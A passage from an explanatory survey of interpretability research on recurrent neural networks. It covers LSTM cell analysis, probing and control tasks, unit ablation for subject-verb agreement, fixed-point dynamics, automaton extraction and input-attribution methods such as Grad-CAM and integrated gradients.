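In *War and Peace*, the LSTM's advantage was largest on the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters, followed in the workshop version of the paper by the space and the quotation mark. In the Linux code, closing braces, brackets and tabs were among the ten characters where its advantage was largest.

Karpathy and colleagues then sorted the closing braces in the Linux code by their distance from the matching opening brace. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's performance stayed roughly constant because the opening brace was outside its window. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The LSTM must therefore have used information from more than 20 characters back, although the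 comparison does not show which cells carried it.

### What the networks got wrong

The same paper sorts the errors of the best LSTM on *War and Peace*. An error here is a character to which the network gave a probability below 50%, and there were about 140,000 of them among 330,000 test characters. Karpathy and colleagues removed one kind of error after another:

| Kind of error | Share of the errors |
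|---|---|
| An n-gram model using the last 1 to 9 characters gets it right | 18% |
| It falls in a word that appeared shortly before | 6% |
| It falls in a word that is rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| It comes right after a space, quotation mark or newline | 37% |
| Everything else | 30% |

An error that fits several rows counts only in the highest one, so reordering the rows would change the shares. The second row covers an odd failure with repeated words. If the network could not predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it usually failed in the same way when the name came up again a few words later.

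Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis on an LSTM with about 50,000 parameters, 26 times fewer than the larger network. It made 44,000 more errors, and the short n-gram models got 36,000 of these right. Making the network larger had therefore mostly improved predictions from the last few characters and left the other kinds of error almost unchanged. They took this as some evidence that progress might need new architectures rather than scale alone.

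This suggestion was cautious and based on two networks trained on one novel, and other observations from the same year complicate it. In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy described an LSTM trained on a mathematics textbook in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It sometimes opened a proof but closed it as a lemma, or never closed a list. These long-range errors became less common in larger and better models.

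As Thomas (2025) notes in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, a new architecture, the transformer, came two years after the post and now dominates. A transformer does not have to compress the past into one hidden state, because its attention mechanism gives each position direct access to earlier ones. Karpathy and colleagues had proposed something similar as a remedy for the "Mary" errors, and researchers later found components in transformers, called induction heads, that continue a repeated sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence. But transformers also became much larger than any network of 2015, so their success does not show how much the LSTM would have improved with scale alone.

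### How many cells were readable?

Karpathy and colleagues picked the cells in their figures by eye, and the paper doesn't report how many they inspected or how many were readable. The blog post gives the share of interpretable cells as "about 5%" but doesn't explain how they were counted. In a layer of 512 cells, 5% would be about 26.

Selecting cells by eye is also a problem, because anyone comparing hundreds of cells with many possible patterns will find some matches in a short passage. A cell that tracks quotation marks in that passage may do something else elsewhere. The paper does not report how well the quote cell's value predicts, over the whole test set, whether a character is inside a quotation.

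The evidence from the cells is also purely observational. Nobody switched off the quote cell to see whether the network would then fail to close quotations. Morcos and colleagues later found that units that look meaningful in image networks can matter little to the network's performance. The comparison with the 20-gram model shows that long-range information reached the output, and the coloured text shows cells that could have carried it, but no experiment in the paper tests whether they did. Later researchers did intervene on single units of recurrent networks, including units for sentiment and grammatical number.

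Karpathy called some of the post's conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and spreads information over many cells. One cell was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link in Wikipedia's source text, but it turned on only after the second opening bracket. Karpathy guessed that a different cell tracked whether one or two brackets had appeared, in which case the readable cell is only part of the mechanism.

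### Negation and intensification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted whole hidden states instead of searching for individual cells. Their networks rated the sentiment of film-review phrases from very negative to very positive. Each network had only 60 hidden units, so the researchers could draw a phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars.

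Adding an intensifier such as "incredibly" or "so much" strengthened the values of a few units. Adding "not" reversed the sign of some units, though less clearly. On a two-dimensional map that places similar hidden states close together, "not good" and "not nice" correctly appeared among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones.

Li and colleagues connect this to a known asymmetry in language. "Good" is the neutral end of its scale (people ask how good a film was, rarely how bad), and "not bad" does not mean "good". They conclude that the network had learned more than a fixed operation for "not". A simpler explanation is that "not" and "bad" are both common in negative reviews, and the network may have partly added up their negative associations. The map alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

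Longer sentences showed a similar asymmetry. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the hidden state towards the negative region, while adding a favourable clause to "I hate the movie" hardly moved it.

Li and colleagues also adapted saliency maps to text, scoring each number that encodes a word by the absolute value of its gradient. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all their networks, most sharply in the LSTMs.

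For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the plain recurrent network's saliency map had high scores for the words of the second clause and scores near zero for those of the first, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have decided the original classification, despite its low saliency scores. A small change to "hate" may have little effect on the network's output, even though deleting the whole clause reverses the result.

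### Searching for patterns

Other researchers built interactive tools so that users would not have to scroll through one cell at a time. In LSTMVis, which Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) introduced in *LSTMVis*, a search starts from a phrase:

1. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold.
2. The tool finds all units whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the stretch. The user can also require that they are below it just before or just after.
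3. It searches a large text for other stretches during which many of the same units stay on.
4. It ranks these by the number of shared units, prefers matches with fewer additional active units when there is a tie, and displays the top 50.

The user can then check what the matches have in common. Using an LSTM trained to predict the next word of newspaper text, Strobelt and colleagues selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", and the matches were all noun phrases. Selections that began like a verb phrase, such as "has invited", mostly returned verb phrases. They then tested this pattern outside the tool by computing which units were active for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a collection annotated by linguists. The two kinds of phrase largely separated, although nobody had trained the network to distinguish them. This is better evidence than a few selected examples, but it is still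 a correlation.

Strobelt and colleagues report from their work with LSTMVis that single units with a clear meaning, like the quote cell, were rare in text and biological sequences. The few exceptions were for quotation marks, brackets and commas, and most of the famous cells of 2015 belong to this small group. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units could be quite meaningful. Some came on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Whether individual units are readable seems to depend partly on how regular the data are.

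RNNVis, a tool that Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) describe in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from the whole vocabulary. For each word w and each unit, it computes the expected response, which is the average change in the unit when the word arrives:

s(w) = average of (h_t − h_{t−1}) over all positions t where the word is w

For LSTMs, it uses the memory value c instead of h. If a word occurs three times and changes a unit by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the unit's expected response to it is the average, 0.4. Averaging is necessary because the same word can affect a unit differently in different contexts, but it hides those differences.

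Ming and colleagues found that a typical word changed almost every unit, and that each unit responded to many words. Their tool therefore groups both words and units, and shows each group of units next to the words that affect it most. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, prepositions such as "with" and "for" formed one group, and "would", "could" and "should" another. In a larger LSTM, "he" and "she" produced nearly the same pattern of responses across 600 units, while "for" produced a very different one. A plain recurrent network changed its hidden state much more at each word than an LSTM did, which fits the LSTM's longer memory.

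The tool also helped one of the authors find an imbalance in the data used to train a network that classified restaurant reviews. The author noticed that strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, and the training data turned out to contain about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the author balanced the data and retrained the network, these words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

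With both tools, people still had to decide what a pattern meant. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) tried to rank cells without human judgement of meaning. They isolated each cell of a trained LSTM, fed it standard signals such as a sudden step or a sine wave, and measured how strongly and how fast it responded. In a network that classified handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the cells that settled quickly in this test also reacted sooner when the network processed a real digit. An isolated cell receives no signals from its neighbours, so it may behave differently in the full network. Hasani and colleagues therefore checked the rankings by ablation, and report that some measures identified cells that contributed significantly to the network's decisions.

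## How did researchers test what recurrent networks had learned?

Karpathy's coloured passages suggested that one LSTM cell tracked quotations, but nobody had checked whether the network relied on it. Over the following years, researchers designed experiments that could refute such claims. Some chose inputs on which a simple trick would fail. Others changed the value of a unit, trained classifiers on hidden states, or worked out how the hidden state as a whole changes over time. Many of these studies used number agreement between subject and verb, as Elman had in 1991.

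### Distracting nouns

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on 9% of these to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

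The LSTM was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences, but most of the test sentences were easy. A second LSTM that received only the common nouns was wrong on 4.2%. Linzen and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences by difficulty. With four attractors, the full LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6%, compared with 84% for networks that received only nouns. The full LSTM must have used the other words to identify the relevant noun. It depended heavily on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained the attractor, the error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word such as "that", and 25% without such a word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

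Linzen and colleagues had trained this LSTM on the same task they used to test it. They also trained another LSTM to predict the next word and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. This second LSTM did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with more than 300 times as many units still got the verb form wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. The researchers concluded that training a network to predict the next word was not enough for it to learn agreement.

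That conclusion held for about two years. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction could reach high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Their tests included nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones, so the networks could not use meaning to find the answer.

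A behavioural test does not reveal how a network gets its answers. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) mention the suspicion that the LSTMs partly relied on shortcuts, such as carrying forward the grammatical number of the first noun in the sentence. Researchers had to examine the networks' internal workings to tell whether they used a shortcut or a grammatical mechanism.

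### Setting a unit by hand

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found much stronger evidence about a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the network's unit values at the end of each review, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when the classifier used all 4,096 units.

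Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. It produced praise at +1, such as "Best hammock ever!", and complaints at −1, though some of the negative reviews also contained praise. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

The unit therefore influences the output, but the paper gives only a few sample reviews for each setting and doesn't measure how often the sentiment matched the setting. It also leaves open whether the network depends on the unit, because other units might serve the same function if someone removed it.

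### Removing a unit

Lakretz and colleagues tested for necessity in one of Gulordava's language models, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They generated sentences from templates, such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", and fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn. Two units stood out:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular attractor ("the boys near the car greet") | 92.0% | 48.0% | less than 10 points lower |
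| Singular subject, plural attractor ("the boy near the cars greets") | 87.2% | less than 10 points lower | 54.2% |

Chance is about 50%, since there are two verb forms. Unit 776 encodes plural subjects and unit 988 singular ones. Removing either unit made little difference when the verb came directly after the subject, because the network could then rely on other units, including ten that tracked the number of the most recent noun. Those ten may also cause some of the network's mistakes, because the two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb.

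The choice of test sentences affected which units researchers could identify as important. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Researchers using only those sentences would have missed unit 988, much as accuracy averaged over all classes hid the role of some units in image networks.

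The two cells work like the toy bracket cell described earlier. They store the subject's grammatical number, then keep it with a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0. To find out what controls these gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict from the network's activations how deeply each word was embedded in the sentence. Unit 1150, which had one of the largest weights in this model, stayed active from the subject to the verb, and then its activity dropped sharply. It had exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of both number cells and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates. While it is active, it therefore pushes both cells to keep the stored number and ignore new nouns.

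This account describes a circuit, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. When Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time, unit 1150 was not one of the two that stood out. Removing it together with the other units related to sentence structure did reduce accuracy on sentences with attractors.

### Training a probe

A search through single units misses information that is spread over many of them. A probe can combine all the activations, and researchers train one as follows:

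1. Run the trained network on texts in which the property of interest is known at every word, and save the hidden states.
2. Leave the network's weights alone and train the probe on the saved states. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and training sets only w and b.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on states from new texts.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, used probes to compare two hypotheses about how a network does arithmetic. Their GRU had 15 hidden units and read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time. One hypothesis was that the network works recursively, setting the 5 aside while it solves the innermost brackets, so after reading the 3 it would hold 2 − 3 = −1. The other was that it keeps a running total and tracks which signs the brackets reverse, so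 at the same point it would hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the values that each strategy requires at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals and 0.52 with the recursive values. But the match with the running totals was poor for expressions that open all their brackets first and close them at the end, like (5 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy for a network that keeps a running total, because it never has to return to an earlier sign. The network therefore only roughly follows the running-total strategy.

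### Changing the state with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to change a network's state and test whether the network uses the information that a probe can read. In their tests, Gulordava's English language model chose the correct verb in 78.1% of difficult real sentences and 70.7% of nonsense ones.

Researchers trained probes to predict the number of the verb from the network's activations. On the memory values of the upper layer, the probes' average accuracy was 91% for sentences that the network got right and 65% for those it got wrong. The researchers also trained a separate probe at each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject worked badly a few words later, while those trained on the words in between worked well at each other's positions. The network apparently stores the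 number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards. In the sentences it got wrong, the information was already less reliable at the subject, before any attractor (an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's) had appeared.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the network right after the subject and moved its state slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

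new h = h − 0.5 × ∂(probe error)/∂h

They changed the memory values in the same way and let the network continue processing the text. This is gradient descent applied to activations instead of weights. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, so the probes had found information that the rest of the network uses. The procedure requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is useful for testing the probe but is not a practical way to improve a language model.

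### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful probe with enough training data might learn a task by itself and score well on almost any hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an LSTM-based system that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. In the matching control task, every distinct word received a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

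selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this larger probe could memorise random tags almost as well as it could learn real ones, its score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method for restraining probes, did not help.

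Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe on both tasks.

Hidden states usually reveal the word, and each word in a control task has a fixed random tag, so the states can help predict the tags. This is an objection to control tasks, which assume that the states hold no such information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption after its own method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score made the method look like the least selective probe, although other tests had indicated the opposite.

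Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to large language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

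Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. But a successful probe shows only that this kind of probe can extract the information. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses it. A linear probe's failure proves little, since the information may be encoded nonlinearly.

### Fixed points

A probe also tests only for a property that researchers have already thought of. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) started instead from how the hidden state changes over time. They looked for fixed points, states that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is constant.

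A network with one unit and no input illustrates the idea. If the weight on its previous state is 2, the update is h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}). Zero is an unstable fixed point. From 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and settles near 0.96, which is a stable fixed point, as is −0.96. Near either stable point, a small disturbance shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store one bit, because its state stays on whichever side of zero a pulse pushes it to.

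In large networks, Sussillo and Barak search for such points numerically. They define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity of the network at state x, and minimise q from many starting states. At a fixed point q is exactly 0. Around each point they approximate the network by a linear system, which shows in which directions disturbances grow or shrink.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three inputs had been positive or negative, which gives eight possible memories. Their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles, which are stable in every direction but one. When they gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the network's state moved closer to a saddle and eventually crossed into the next memory. The last two fixed points had no obvious use. Although nobody had designed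 it that way, this network's hidden states behave like the states of a small automaton.

### A line from negative to positive

Networks that judge sentiment were organised differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a curve in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. A set of stable points like this is called a line attractor. Neutral words barely move the network's state, while a word like "delicious" pushes it towards one end of the curve and "mediocre" towards the other. The position after the last word decides the classification.

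For the curve to serve as a memory, a push along it must last. In the linear approximation, a disturbance in a given direction is multiplied by a factor λ at every word. It shrinks to about 37% of its size after

τ = |1/ln|λ||

words. For λ = 0.999, τ is about 1,000. For λ = 0.99, it is about 100. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured roughly 1,000 words for the slowest direction, which runs along the curve, and roughly 100 for the next two. The average review had about 175 words. With λ = 0.999, 84% of the effect of the first word would remain after 175 words, against 17% with λ = 0.99.

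The researchers concluded that the network mostly counts positive and negative words. They found much the same mechanism in four kinds of recurrent network and three collections of reviews, though one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation.

Counting ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". A bag-of-words model, which also ignores order, classified 93.37% of the Yelp reviews correctly and the LSTM 95.05%, so the LSTM had learned a little more than counting. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks, so there may have been less beyond counting to explain. The linear approximation predicted the next hidden state with an error of around 10%, but the errors built up over a whole review, and it classified much worse than the real LSTM.

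A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined word order in an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained GRU again had a line attractor, which kept a lasting memory of sentiment. It also had directions in which the effect of each modifier faded within a few words.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the method to networks that classify users' requests. It reports that N classes produce an attractor of N − 1 dimensions, such as a line for two classes or a triangle for three.

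### Learning an automaton by asking questions

For networks that do resemble automata, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided the huge grids of boxes that had held back extraction in the 1990s. They used L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language and whether its proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that shows this.

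A trained network can classify a string to determine whether it belongs to the language. To check an automaton proposed by L\*, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough automaton built from the network's hidden states, beginning with a single box that contains all of them. When the two automata disagree, the researchers run the strings in question through the network. If the proposal was wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the boxes were too coarse, the researchers split one of them and compare again. The first split can add several boxes, but each later split adds only one.

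They tested the method on seven small benchmark languages, including the one Omlin and Giles had used, strings without three 0s in a row. It recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. On harder languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average. The old grid, even with only two intervals per unit, did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The agreement scores measure how faithful the automaton is to the network, which Omlin and Giles had not tested.

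The counterexamples could reveal errors that ordinary testing missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found a string that the network wrongly accepted, "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method could not extract a usable automaton from this network within 400 seconds, probably because no small one describes it. Even when the two automata agree, they may not match the network on every string.

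### Codes that a linear probe misses

Most of the interventions on hidden states assume that a network stores each piece of information along its own directions. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks store everything this way. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in GRUs that read up to nine random symbols and then had to repeat them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units all repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

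Csordás and colleagues looked for a separate group of directions for each position in the sequence. If one group stores the third symbol, copying its values from another run should change the third symbol of the output and nothing else. This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. A search for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols succeeded in the mid-sized networks but also failed in the smallest.

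The gates suggested another explanation. In a small network they closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. A decimal number works in a similar way. In 0.372, the digits 3, 7 and 2 share one number, and the size of each contribution shows its place. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because its layers lie one inside another. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, they changed the state to

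new h = h + s_j × (e_B − e_A)

where e_A and e_B are learned patterns for the two symbols and s_j is a learned scale for the position. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of intervention produced the intended output.

| Hidden units | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
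| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, an analysis restricted to linear directions would have found almost none of the symbols, although the networks had stored them all. The result refutes the strong hypothesis but doesn't show that onion codes are common, because the larger networks, which had more room, developed linear codes. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about structured state-space models, newer recurrent designs meant to avoid the transformer's attention mechanism, which can require a lot of computation. These models also have to fit a growing sequence into a hidden state of fixed size, but the GRU experiments don't show whether they use onion codes.

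## How do attribution methods score the parts of an input?

Attribution methods score the parts of a network's input, whereas probes and fixed points describe its hidden states. Researchers introduced most of the well-known attribution methods between 2013 and 2017, often to fix a flaw in an earlier one.

A function with two inputs is enough to show why the methods disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² × x₂

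When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If either input were 0, the output would be 0. There is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two inputs.

### Gradients and saturation

In the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, a pixel's score is the size of the gradient of the class score S with respect to that pixel. A colour pixel has three values, and the map keeps the largest of the three gradients:

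M(pixel) = max over colours c of |∂S/∂I_c|

The program gets all these gradients from a single backward pass through the network, so a map takes very little time to compute.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to find objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only on the names of the objects. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they started from the most salient pixels and used a colour-based program to extend them to the rest of it. With five guesses allowed per image, the resulting boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. The winner of that year's competition, a system trained to locate objects, had an error of 29.9%.

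For the example function, the gradient is (2x₁x₂, x₁²), which is (2, 1) when both inputs are 1. Researchers often multiply the gradient by the input. In a linear model, this gives exactly what each input adds to the output. Here it gives (2, 1) again, but these scores cannot be shares of the output because they add up to 3 and the output is 1. They describe the effect of small changes to each input. Raising x₁ by 1% raises the output by about 2%, and raising x₂ by 1% raises it by 1%.

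A gradient can also be zero for an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the saliency score of x is also 0, although setting x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. An image network might saturate in the same way when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for "dog", so that no small change to any one part changes the output.

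### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted sharper pictures of what units in the higher layers of their network respond to. A related method, deconvolution, had not given recognisable images for those layers.

Ordinary backpropagation works from the output back to the input. At each ReLU unit, it passes the gradient on if the unit was active and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the gradient arriving from above must be positive:

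passed on = gradient from above, if the unit was active and this gradient is positive; otherwise 0

For the score ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with both inputs at 1, the ordinary gradient is (1, −1), because x₂ lowers the score. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), because it removes the signals from units that lower the output. This makes the pictures much cleaner.

Springenberg and colleagues' evidence for the method was a side-by-side comparison of these pictures with those from the older methods. They note that the result is no longer a true gradient. The method also still has the saturation problem, because it blocks the signal at every inactive unit.

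### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) identified another fault in guided backpropagation. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method produced nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The picture showed fine detail such as stripes and ears, but did not separate the evidence for the two classes.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. A convolutional layer applies many small filters at every position of the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map A^k, the average gradient of the class score y over its Z positions:

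α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A^k(position)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A^k)

Suppose one feature map is active on the cat's fur and another on the dog's muzzle. For "cat", the first has a positive weight and the second a negative one, so only the cat remains in the heat map. For "dog", the signs are reversed. The heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 positions in the paper's networks, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by the guided backpropagation picture to recover the detail. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

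An earlier method, CAM, made similar maps but required a particular design for the network's last layers. Networks rebuilt with that design misclassified about 3% more of the test images. Grad-CAM doesn't require rebuilding or retraining the network.

To test their maps, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers pictures made from photographs with two kinds of object and asked which of the two each picture showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. They also covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed, a technique called occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Grad-CAM's heat maps correlated only weakly with these changes (a rank correlation of 0.254), but more than those of guided backpropagation (0.168).

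The researchers also trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

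### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradients describe how an output would change if the input changed, but a user may want to know how much each part of the input contributed to the current output. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried to divide the output among the pixels. A pixel's score is positive if it is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it.

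The method starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output. It then works backwards, and each unit hands its relevance to the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation x_i and a weight w_ij to unit j, its contribution is z_ij = x_i × w_ij, and it receives

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

where z_j is the sum of all contributions to unit j plus its bias. A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above. Apart from what the biases absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

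Suppose a unit with relevance 6 and no bias receives contributions of 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The first input gets 6 × 4/3 = 8 and the second gets 6 × (−1/3) = −2, which again total 6. But if the contributions were 4 and −3.9, the sum would be only 0.1, and the inputs would get 240 and −234. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies for such extreme values. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, but this loses some relevance. The other divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, weighting the two groups by factors α and β that add up to 1.

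Bach and colleagues applied the method to neural networks and to an older kind of image classifier based on counts of small visual patterns. For the older kind, they again supported the method with heat maps, in which blue sky seemed to count as evidence for "aeroplane" and patches of wood and plaster that resembled fur counted as evidence for "cat". *What is relevant in a text document?* later applied the method to text, scoring words for and against a topic.

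### Integrated gradients

By 2017 there were many methods and no agreed way to choose between them. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the obvious test, which is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the output falls. They objected that the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, so the output might fall for that reason alone. Another common test checks whether the scores lie on the object, but a network may really be using the background. They therefore began with axioms, properties that any good method should have:

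- **Sensitivity.** If the input differs from a neutral baseline in only one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a score other than zero.
- **Dummy.** A variable that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their units are arranged.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
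- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two small networks:

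ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Their outputs are always equal. They only subtract the 1 at different stages, but relevance propagation scores the inputs differently in the two networks.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each variable:

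IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For the saturated function, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole output.

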